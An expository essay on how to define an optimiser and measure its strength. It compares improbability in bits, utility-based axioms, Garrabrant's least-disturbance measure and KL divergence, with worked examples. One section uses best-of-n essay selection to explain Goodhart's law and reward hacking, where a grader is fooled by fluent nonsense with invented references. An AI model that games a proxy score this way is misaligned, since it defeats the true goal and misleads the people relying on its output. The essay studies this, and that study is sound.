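# Weak and strong optimisers: how to measure an optimiser's strength and what it predicts

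## What an optimiser is and what its strength could mean

An optimiser is a process that reliably pushes outcomes towards some target. Examples include a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve and a team of builders putting up a house. In computer science the word has a narrower meaning. An optimisation algorithm takes a set of permitted options and a rule that scores each one, and returns the option with the best score or one close to it. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, use the word more broadly. They want one concept that covers software, living things and future machines, because they expect the danger of a powerful AI system to come from its ability to push the world hard in some direction.

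Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an optimiser. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, lists finding one among its core research problems in *Defining optimization*. Researchers also have not agreed on what makes one optimiser stronger than another. This matters in practice because people often warn that a strong enough AI would do something, or offer reassurance that a particular system is too weak to do it, and such claims don't mean much without a definition of strength.

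### Two definitions

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a much larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. He calls the larger set the basin of attraction. For example, a ball in a steep valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone knocks it sideways halfway down.

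His other example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x of 1.0 and repeatedly moves x a small step in the direction that lowers (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. If someone pauses the program and changes x to 3, it resumes lowering the same quantity from there and eventually prints the same digits it would have printed anyway. Most software would crash or print a wrong answer after such a change. Billiard balls lack this property, because moving one while they are rolling makes them all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite also lacks it, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

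Alex Altair gives a simpler definition in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). He says that optimisation occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering over time. An ordering is a ranking of all possible states, with ties allowed. In one of his examples, space probes land on a cratered planet and roll to the crater floors, and lower positions rank higher. In another, a rocket carries samples back to Earth, and every state with the samples safely home ranks above every state without them. The definition doesn't require anyone to have the ranking in mind, so it can cover craters, which have no preferences, and biological evolution, which has no explicit target.

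That simplicity lets an observer take whatever a system happened to do, rank the final state at the top, and call the system a very strong optimiser. Altair raised this problem himself, and a follow-up draft on inferring minimisers uses description length to address it, on the grounds that a real target should have a short description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already set a similar condition in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He held that calling something an optimiser is useful only if stating its goal and its power shortens the total description of what one observes afterwards.

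### Hard cases

Under an older family of definitions, a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower if the system were missing. Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, criticised these definitions with an example that he largely credits to Abram Demski. Water evaporates or spills from a bottle without a cap, so by these definitions the cap optimises for water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object that some other optimiser designed for the job. Filan conceded that the example is not decisive, because "rigid object of a certain shape" describes a cap more simply than a description in terms of goals. He therefore added the example of his liver, which is hard to describe. He would earn nothing without it, yet it seems wrong to say that it optimises his bank balance.

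The same test also misses real optimisers, as Filan later noted in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a robot is pushing a box to a mark while a spare robot waits to take over if it stops. The test misses the first robot because the box would reach the mark without it, even though the first robot is doing the pushing.

Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap as an optimiser. Water inside the bottle stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and a molecule that someone moves outside does not come back. Altair's definition also excludes the cap, because the sealed water does not move up any ranking. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. He argues that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star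 does the orbiting. Filan instead wanted a definition that someone could check by inspecting a system's inner workings without running it. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

A thermostat passes both Flint's test and Altair's. It brings a cold room to the set temperature, and does so again after someone opens a window. Natural selection also passes in a stable environment, where populations that start out different tend to get better at surviving and reproducing. It fits Flint's definition less well in a changing environment, because the target states shift.

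These systems have little in common internally. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, separates processes that try many candidates, score each one and keep the best (selection) from processes that act once in the real world, where every action changes what is possible next (control). Natural selection is of the first kind. A thermostat is a controller with a sensor, a heater and a rule for corrections, and it does not search. A chess program is a controller that contains a selection process. It plays a single game in which each move affects what is possible next, but it chooses each move by examining many continuations. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper Demski was answering, uses the word "optimiser" only for systems that search internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside them. By that definition the chess program is an optimiser, but thermostats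 and plants are not, even though plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings.

Some readers think the wide definitions include too much. A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that its definition would group pandemics and runaway global warming with AI. The reviewer argued that learning sets agents apart, meaning the ability to steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one they are in. Altair accepted, in response to a similar complaint, that solar flares probably count as optimisers. He treats optimisation as the broad class and agents as the dangerous part of it. The reviewer's objection is a good reason not to infer that something is dangerous just because it is called an optimiser, but it is no reason to drop the broad class.

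### The same target, pursued weakly or strongly

Flint adds a robot to the valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target is unchanged, but the ball alone would stop at a barrier across the slope, whereas the robot could lift the ball over. Flint therefore says the ball has a weak degree of optimisation, and the ball with its robot a stronger degree. A commenter under Filan's post made the same point with a superintelligent bottle cap that has manufacturing arms and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap has the same effect in a much narrower range of circumstances.

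The target can also change while the strength stays the same. Flint notes that flipping one sign in the robot's code makes it just as good at bringing the ball to the highest point.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) build this separation into their mathematics by defining an optimiser as a function with three inputs: a power k, a target that gives each state of the world a value, and a starting probability for each state. The function returns new probabilities, which match the starting ones when k = 0. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states with the highest possible value or close to it. One version, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × the state's value), then rescales the results to sum to one.

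They also describe a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn. Both going straight is worth 0.9, one turning is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train turns, and both turning causes a crash, worth 0. If all four states start equally likely, the Boltzmann formula at power 1 gives the best state a probability of 35% and the crash 14%. At power 10, the best state has a probability of 88% and the crash about one chance in 9,000. If the target wrongly values the crash at 1.0 and the other values stay the same, the crash has a probability of 31% at power 1, not much above the 25% it started with, and 70% at power 10. The same mistake in the target matters much only when the optimiser is strong.

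An optimiser's strength is harder to infer from its behaviour than to set in a formula. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a measure that is lowest when a system acts at random and highest when it takes the uniquely best action. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high. If the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders aimlessly. It therefore conflates having a goal with being able to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard count this among the technical problems that a better measure could fix. They worry more that the same behaviour fits many goals, such as reaching this piece of cheese or reaching any cheese, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if one doesn't accept that conclusion, one has to specify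 a goal before asking how strongly a system pursues it.

### Choosing an essay

Suppose a teacher wants one good essay. A writing program produces n essays at random, a grading program scores each one, and a chooser keeps the essay with the highest score. Engineers use this procedure, called best-of-n sampling, to choose among a language model's answers, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes.

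The true goal is what the teacher wants, an essay that is good on a careful reading. The proxy is the grader's score, which stands in for quality because the chooser can measure it. The baseline is the spread of essays that a single random draw would give. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and the chooser's policy is to look at n scores and keep the essay with the highest. With n = 1 there is no optimisation. Raising n makes the chooser stronger without changing the writer, the grader or the target.

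Now suppose that one essay in a thousand is fluent nonsense with invented references, and that the grader scores such essays above every honest one. An option that does very well on the proxy but badly on the true goal is called an exploit. With n = 10, the chance that the batch contains an exploit is about 1%, so the chooser almost always returns an honest essay, and if the score has any merit, that essay is usually better than one picked at random. The chance rises to 63% with n = 1,000 and to over 99% with n = 5,000, at which point the teacher almost always receives nonsense.

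This tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal under optimisation is called Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Photons = Tokens*, 2026). In Marilyn Strathern's familiar version, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure (repeated in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). In machine learning, earning a high score by means that defeat the true goal is called reward hacking.

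The familiar form is too sweeping. For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a common pattern in which real quality rises with n at first and falls only later, so selecting by the measure helps for a while. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that some proxies never turn harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always lower performance on the target; the result depends on the measure, the available options and the surroundings. In the essay case, a larger n does no such damage if the writing program cannot produce nonsense that fools the grader.

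### What people mean by strength

Changing n is an obvious way to adjust the essay chooser's strength, but most systems have no such setting, and people mean several different things when they call them strong or weak.

Yudkowsky judges an optimiser's strength by its result, regardless of how it got there. An optimiser is strong in his sense if an outcome at least as good would have been very unlikely under the baseline, and he measures that improbability in bits. Others use strength to mean the amount of search, so a chooser with a thousand candidates is stronger than one with ten. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post calls the effect on the world "power" and the work of the search "effort". The two can differ, since a good editor who reworks a single draft may match the best of a thousand random essays with very little search.

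An optimiser's strength could also mean its breadth. The essay chooser and a chess program are both narrow, since neither can do the other's task. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and call it the "optimization power" concept. Yudkowsky uses "optimization power" for the improbability of a result, and Dovetail's *Optimization* uses it for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Readers therefore have to check which meaning an author intends.

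Strength could also mean the quality of a system's model of the world. Demski points out that a search inside a system can do only as well as that model allows. A planner that compares a million routes on an outdated map may choose one that ends at a demolished bridge. Another possible meaning is consistency. A chooser that always keeps the top essay optimises more strongly than one that keeps the top essay on some days and a random one on others, even if both can find the top essay.

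Dovetail lists more possible measures of strength, including how long the system keeps moving up the ordering, how much disturbance it withstands and how easily someone could give it a new target. A system can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, a chess program does a huge amount of search but only within one narrow domain, while a tree does no search but can regrow from a stump.

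The choice of measure affects which failures we can safely assume a weak optimiser won't have. Ten draws are unlikely to include an exploit that appears in one essay in a thousand, but almost certain to include one that appears in every second essay. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, while some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent improve on the status quo. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which would mean we can know that weakness protects without knowing how weak an optimiser has to be.

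It also affects what we should predict about a system. Someone who knows the teacher's grader, and only that the chooser is "strong", might expect the highest-scoring essay that anyone could write. They would expect a much more ordinary essay if they knew that the chooser draws ten essays from one particular writing program. How much can we predict from a system's goal and its strength, and when do we need to know how the system works?

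## Measuring strength by how unlikely the result was

In his 2008 blog post *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggested that one can judge an optimiser by how small a target it hits. His example was the Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange its atoms, only a tiny fraction would make a vehicle, and fewer still would make one as good as the Corolla. Better cars are possible, so the Corolla isn't optimal, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target. Yudkowsky sketched a way to turn this into a number, which he discussed at more length later that year in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Other researchers have since tried to repair or replace this measure.

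### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome if the optimiser did not act. Start with the outcome that the optimiser reached. Add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome that ranks as high or higher. The total is the chance of doing at least as well without the optimiser. The strength in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of that chance:

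bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline, and the optimiser reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance of doing as well by luck is 1/4 and the optimiser scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst none. Each further bit halves the chance. A 20-bit result has a chance of about one in a million, so random search would need around a million tries to match it. Because the scale is logarithmic, the scores of independent achievements add up. Hitting a one-in-four target and a separate one-in-eight target is a one-in-32 result, which scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

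With a single random draw as the baseline, the essay chooser's best of ten gets 4.2 bits on average on the grader's ranking, and its best of a thousand gets 10.8. Doubling the number of essays adds about one bit. The fluent nonsense in that example fills the top thousandth of the grader's ranking, so an essay that gets less than about 10 bits cannot be nonsense. Someone who knows how rare exploits are in the baseline can therefore use this measure to work out the strength at which an optimiser can find them.

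The number of bits depends on whose ranking one uses. A nonsense essay scores at least 10 bits on the grader's ranking but none on the teacher's, because the teacher ranks every other essay at least as high.

### Improbable, valuable and difficult results

Yudkowsky gives an example in which a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the safe one counts as 1 bit of optimisation, the same as turning a coin to show heads.

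Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, raised the opposite case. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. Commenters attributed this to the problem rather than the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

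The reply is right about what the number measures, but it does not resolve Armstrong's worry. How much good or harm an AI could do depends on how value is spread over the outcomes as well as on how many bits of optimisation the AI can produce.

Bits don't measure difficulty either. A commenter under Armstrong's post compared subtraction with a famously hard logic problem. Suppose each problem has exactly one correct answer, a string of 100 binary digits. In the subtraction problem, the string is the difference between two given numbers. In the logic problem, it assigns true or false to each of 100 variables so that a long formula comes out true. A random guess has the same tiny chance of being right in both, so each solution scores 100 bits. But a pocket calculator can do the subtraction, while no known method solves every case of the logic problem quickly.

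Yudkowsky had answered a similar complaint in 2008. He said that a problem's difficulty depends on who is searching for the solution. Programmers had recently built a program that plays provably correct checkers, but he thought it absurd to conclude that playing checkers takes no optimisation. That is a good reason to keep difficulty out of the definition. To account for efficiency, he suggested dividing the bits by the resources used and calling the result intelligence.

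Another critic objected that exhaustive search gets the maximum score if resources don't count. But the measure applies to what a particular system achieves with its hardware and by its deadline. Exhaustive search scores nothing on a problem with a billion billion candidates if the machine is switched off after a year without finding an answer. The critic largely accepted this, but pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different scores, so one has to specify the limits. Armstrong accepted a related consequence, that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant.

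A harder case came up in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel that reviews several measures. One button produces the best possible world according to your preferences, and another produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort. If there are a million equally likely worlds and the taco world ranks in the middle, pressing the first button scores about 20 bits and pressing the second scores 1.

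A better baseline shrinks the gap. If the baseline is pressing a button at random, the best world has a probability of one half and scores 1 bit, while the taco scores zero. The commenter who proposed the case accepted that such a baseline might help, but thought that finding it was most of the problem. To know that a taco is less likely in a desert than in Berkeley, you already have to understand what makes tacos hard to get in a desert.

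### What would have happened otherwise

The choice of baseline can affect the score more than anything else does. Armstrong described a program whose goal is to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, so it prints 0. If the printer has room for ten digits and every printable number is equally likely under the baseline, the program scores 33 bits. With room for twenty digits, it scores 66 bits for printing the same 0, because there are more bad answers it could have printed.

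Yudkowsky noticed that people choose baselines without realising it. A solution that is obvious to humans doesn't seem improbable to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. He thought people said AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing machines with a baseline that already included human intelligence. He would have compared them with random noise.

In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that a baseline makes strength depend on the observer's ignorance. If you write an optimisation algorithm yourself, you know where it will end up. Its result doesn't surprise you, so it seems to score zero bits, and any system measures as weaker the more you learn about it.

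Altair replied that the baseline deliberately leaves out the optimiser, so the number measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed that no optimiser was at work. It stays the same even after you learn that there is one and are no longer surprised. Baker still thought it odd to define optimisation by an observer's probabilities, and said that nobody would define an atom that way. Altair answered that the bits measure how much optimisation there is, as length measures an object, and that he defines optimisation separately, as movement up an ordering.

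Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner is almost certain that the room would stay untidy without the robot, and gives it a 1/2,048 probability of being tidy in that case. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. These bits come from the owner's confidence about what would happen without the robot, not from doubt about the robot. If the owner became surer and lowered the probability to 1/4,096, the robot would score 12 bits, so more knowledge can raise the score.

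Some readers remained uneasy that the measure compares the real world with an imagined one. The same participant suggested a controlled experiment instead, setting up the untidy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens each time. This answers the philosophical objection for setups that can be repeated, but not for things that exist only once, such as an economy. Even for rooms, the experiment would need thousands of them to detect a one-in-2,048 event, and about a trillion to detect a 40-bit one. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can compute exact figures for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate.

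Demski raises a more serious doubt about whether one can build the baseline without already knowing where the optimiser is. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure the friend's optimisation, one imagines a baseline driver who turns at random at every junction. But Yudkowsky's real beliefs don't include such a driver. He expects the car to reach the airport despite the unpredictable turns because he knows that the friend is trying to get there.

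To set the baseline, he must therefore forget that the friend has a goal but remember everything else about the city and the car. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would have to detect agents. He concludes that the measure is for checking an optimiser one has already found. This matters most for systems with no clear boundary, such as markets, because it is much less clear what to remove to imagine the world without a market than to imagine a room without its robot.

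Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) offers a comparison that doesn't require removing the agent. It subtracts the bits of the starting state from the bits of the final state, then subtracts the average gain over many possible starting states, to allow for systems that gain bits by default. For example, a system that goes from a one-in-4 state to a one-in-32 state gains 3 bits. If the average gain over the same period is 1 bit, 2 bits remain. Someone still has to choose the starting states and give every state a probability.

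### Why utilities are hard to include

A ranking orders outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. Suppose an optimiser reaches the second best of three equally likely outcomes. Its score is 0.585 bits whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the score should be higher in the first case, so they looked for a measure that uses utilities.

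A utility function gives each outcome a number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising the average value of some utility function, called their expected utility. The choices don't determine the function's scale or zero point, because multiplying every utility by 2 or adding 90 to all of them would leave the choices unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly use different scales and zero points for the same temperatures. A measure of strength that changes when someone rescales the utilities therefore depends on something arbitrary.

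Altair encountered this problem in 2012, when he considered dividing the change in expected utility by its starting value. The resulting ratio doesn't depend on the utility function's scale, but it still depends on where zero is set. An improvement from 10 to 15 scores 0.5. Adding 90 to every utility makes it an improvement from 100 to 105, which scores 0.05.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring utility from the worst outcome. Each outcome's weight is its baseline probability multiplied by how far its utility is above the worst. The score is the negative logarithm of the share of the total weight that belongs to outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, reaching the 4 gives a share of 4/7, or 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score for the 4 to 1.58 bits, even though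 the three possible outcomes have the same probabilities and utilities as before.

They rejected the formula because of this kind of sensitivity. They also wrote that an imaginary outcome could make the score as low as one likes, but that does not follow from the formula. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original number and the utilities stop mattering. Another fault is that the worst outcome always has zero weight, so the second best of three outcomes scores zero however good it is, and that was the case they wanted to fix.

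John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, found a different link between utility and bits. An efficient code gives shorter labels to likelier outcomes, with a label of −log₂ q bits for an outcome of probability q. Wentworth showed how to turn any utility function over a finite set of outcomes into a probability distribution, for instance by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Outcomes with high utility then have short labels, and maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average label length. In his example, a builder who turns lumber into a house shortens the description of the world in a code that gives short labels to worlds with a house.

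For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the powers of 2 are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25. Dividing each by 25 gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the labels are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. Moving from the 3 to the 4 saves 1 bit. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the preferences unchanged, but the same move now saves 2 bits. The number of bits saved is the difference in utility, so it depends on the arbitrary scale chosen for utility.

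Wentworth wanted a new foundation for thinking about agents, and the equivalence may well provide one, but it doesn't supply a unit of strength. One commenter suggested that the scale might be meaningful, since real systems don't always take the best option and the scale could represent how strongly they prefer better ones. It would then be the same kind of quantity as the power k in the Boltzmann optimiser. As someone pointed out in reply, one would still need a way to find the scale.

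### Six requirements and what satisfies them

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped testing formulas one by one and wrote down what a good one should do. They assumed that the score depends on the baseline probabilities, the probabilities that the optimiser brings about, and a utility function. They required that:

1. A small change in any of these inputs changes the score only a little.
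2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the baseline.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If an optimiser produces one set of probabilities with chance λ and another with chance 1 − λ, its score is the average of the two scores with the same weights.

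They also hoped for an "interesting" measure, one that would reveal something hard to see from utilities alone. They took Claude Shannon's information theory as their model because it builds a new and useful quantity out of probabilities.

Their result was negative, because a score meets all six requirements only if it is the expected value of the original utility function after a change of scale and zero point. The sixth requirement makes the score of an uncertain result the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, so each outcome has a score of its own. The fifth requires these scores to rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. Two functions that rank every gamble the same way differ only in scale and zero point, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The fourth requirement fixes the zero point by making the baseline's average score zero, which leaves only the scale to choose.

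One measure the theorem allows was proposed in a comment on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's earlier post. It counts how many standard deviations an optimiser raises expected utility above the baseline, which is expected utility with the baseline average subtracted and the standard deviation as the unit. Because the theorem also allows the scale to depend on the baseline and the utilities in some complicated way, they called it only moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six requirements, and asked which one to drop.

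Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the others. For an uncertain result, the paper averages the number of bits over the possible outcomes. Its counterexample to the fifth requirement has three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One optimiser gets the 3 for certain. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so it scores −log₂(2/3) = 0.585 bits. Another optimiser flips a coin between the 0 and the 4. The 0 scores 0 bits and the 4 scores −log₂(1/3) = 1.585 bits, so the average is 0.792 bits. The coin flip scores higher, although its expected utility is 2 and the first optimiser's is 3.

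Yudkowsky's measure does worse when doing nothing is included in the comparison. If the optimiser leaves the baseline as it is, expected utility is 2.33 and the average score is 0.72 bits, but under the fourth requirement the score should be zero. The measure therefore ranks the coin-flip first, doing nothing second and the certain 3 last, the reverse of their order by expected utility.

Altair would not count this as a defect. His definition uses only an ordering, and he thinks utilities belong to agents, which need them to choose between risky actions. He gives the example of five states ranked from A (worst) to E (best). An agent choosing between a 70% chance of D with a 30% chance of B, and a 60% chance of E with a 40% chance of A, has to put a number on how much better E is than D. Natural selection never makes such a choice; it produces mutations, and some of the carriers die.

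*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that measuring optimisation eventually requires utilities as well as a ranking of outcomes. Most real systems have uncertain results, and a ranking often can't show which of two uncertain results reflects more optimisation. Averaging the bits gives an answer, but only by using the bits as the values of the outcomes. In the example above, the three outcomes count as 0, 0.585 and 1.585 whatever their utilities are. An optimiser that scores well on average is then one that maximises this substitute reward.

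The argument does not apply to systems that follow a single fixed path, the ones Altair was studying. Even for those systems, the choice of when to measure still matters, because a system may let things get worse for a while to do better later. The argument does hold for language models, markets and other systems with uncertain results. An average number of bits favours rare successes over reliable moderate ones, so it is not a neutral summary of an optimiser's strength.

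### Counting the least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent theory, suggested dropping the sixth requirement. His measure starts from how far an optimiser has disturbed the baseline, whether or not the change was an improvement. It then counts only the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility, and treats changes that did not help as wasted motion.

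MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measured the disturbance with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of p × log₂(p/p′), where p is the outcome's baseline probability and p′ is its new one. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance, measured from the new probabilities, that would return expected utility to its baseline level.

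Suppose good and bad outcomes each have a baseline probability of 1/2, and an optimiser raises the chance of the good one to 3/4. No smaller change would do as well, so its score is ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.21 bits. Raising the chance to 0.6 scores 0.03 bits, and raising it to 0.9 scores 0.74. If an optimiser tosses a coin to choose between 0.6 and 0.9, the good outcome again has a 3/4 chance overall, which scores 0.21 bits, but the average of the two separate scores is 0.38. This difference breaks the sixth requirement. The measure scores a whole distribution of results, and a score for each outcome can't be recovered from it.

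It does satisfy the other five, and it corrects the ranking in the three-outcome example:

| What the optimiser brings about | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | Garrabrant's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline, unchanged | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| The 3 for certain | 3 | 0.585 | 0.14 |
| A coin-flip between 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.792 | −0.02 |

A guaranteed utility of 3 scores only 0.14 bits because another distribution has the same expected utility and is much closer to the baseline. It gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

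The measure behaves oddly near certainty. In the two-outcome case, the score grows without limit as the chance of the good outcome approaches 1, so a perfectly reliable optimiser has infinite strength even if its task was to turn a coin to heads. This happens because of the direction in which the formula compares the two distributions. If they are swapped, the least disturbance that guarantees an outcome at least as good as a given one exactly equals Yudkowsky's number of bits for that outcome, which is 1 for the coin and 11 for the tidy room. The two proposals therefore differ mainly in whether the optimiser has to guarantee a good outcome or only raise the average.

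One reader questioned whether strength should follow expected utility. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or successfully rob a person at gunpoint. If the job pays more, taking it shows more optimisation under the fifth requirement, although the robbery may be much harder to pull off. Someone defended the requirement by replying that one may want to credit only useful optimisation. The reader's concern was that valuable results may take little skill, while Armstrong's was that improbable results may be worth little. We need to measure how difficult a system's results are to achieve if we want to forecast what it could do against resistance, and how valuable they are if we want to forecast how well it will serve its goal.

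MacDermott, Fox and colleagues later defined a related measure of how goal-directed a system is, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They give algorithms for computing it in causal models and in Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. They adapted a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The measure works with one known utility function or a class of candidates, so an observer doesn't need to know the exact goal in advance.

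## Measuring strength by search, range and ability

Nobody can count bits of optimisation exactly for most real systems, so researchers also measure strength by how far a system has moved from its starting behaviour, how many kinds of problem it can handle or how long a task it can finish.

### Distance from the baseline

The number of essays n measures how hard the essay chooser searches. It doesn't apply to a writing program trained to produce better essays directly, because that program writes only one essay at a time. Both systems have a distance from the baseline, which is the difference between the essays they return and those the original writing program would have produced.

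The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which also appears in Garrabrant's proposal. Researchers who train language models compute it in the opposite direction from his, averaging over the new distribution instead of the baseline:

KL = Σ p′ × log₂(p′/p)

As before, p is an outcome's baseline probability and p′ its new one. For the optimiser that raises the chance of the good outcome from 1/2 to 3/4, this direction gives 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) = 0.19 bits instead of 0.21. The formula doesn't take into account which outcomes are better, so the divergence would be the same if the optimiser had raised the chance of the bad outcome to 3/4 instead.

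Best-of-n has an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use to measure it:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives the answer in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The derivation gives each essay a position u from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assumes no ties. A single random essay is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n falls below u only if all n essays do, which has probability uⁿ, so choosing the best multiplies the likelihood of position u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Averaging this logarithm over the best of n essays, for which ln u averages −1/n, gives the formula.

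For n = 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.91 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats, or about 8.5 bits. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same chooser 10.8 bits on average. For n = 1, where the chooser does nothing, the KL divergence is 0 but Yudkowsky's measure averages 1.44 bits. This average is above zero because half of all random essays land in the top half and score at least 1 bit, a quarter land in the top quarter and score at least 2, and so on. The gap between the two measures approaches about 2.3 bits as n grows. Both measures rise with n, so they always rank best-of-n choosers in the same order, but only the KL divergence is zero when there is no optimisation.

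KL divergence and Yudkowsky's measure can disagree about other systems. A chooser might ignore the grader and return only essays that begin with a particular word, which opens one essay in a thousand. Its KL divergence from the baseline is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, which is more than that of a chooser that picks the best of a thousand essays. If the opening word has nothing to do with quality, its essays are no better than random ones, so it averages 1.44 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, the same as random choice.

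Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using the KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. They compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that its answers earn higher scores. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement may not affect the score. Conversely, a very small change in the right place could alter a model's behaviour substantially.

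They found that the divergence gave clean trends within a single method. They also considered measuring optimisation by the proxy score itself, which made the two methods look much more alike. However, a proxy score only works for comparing systems that pursue the same proxy, and its units are as arbitrary as those of any utility function.

Despite the warning, the KL divergence is still useful for comparing methods, because it limits how common a rare behaviour can become. If one baseline essay in a thousand is fluent nonsense, any system that returns nonsense every time must be at least 10 bits from the baseline, however its developers built it. A system only 8 bits away must sometimes return something else. This guarantee is weak, since a system that picks the best of a thousand baseline essays is only 8.5 bits away and returns nonsense 63% of the time.

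### The range of problems a system can handle

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would cover people, animals and any kind of machine. They looked for an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which compares a person with a group of other people. A relative scale would suit machines poorly, because some might perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the comparison group would keep changing as technology improved.

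They also needed a way to give a goal to something that can't understand instructions. Researchers who test animals guide them with food, and Legg and Hutter used rewards in the same way. In their model, an agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The agent's value in that environment is its expected reward, with weights over time that add up to 1. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, writes the whole score as:

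intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

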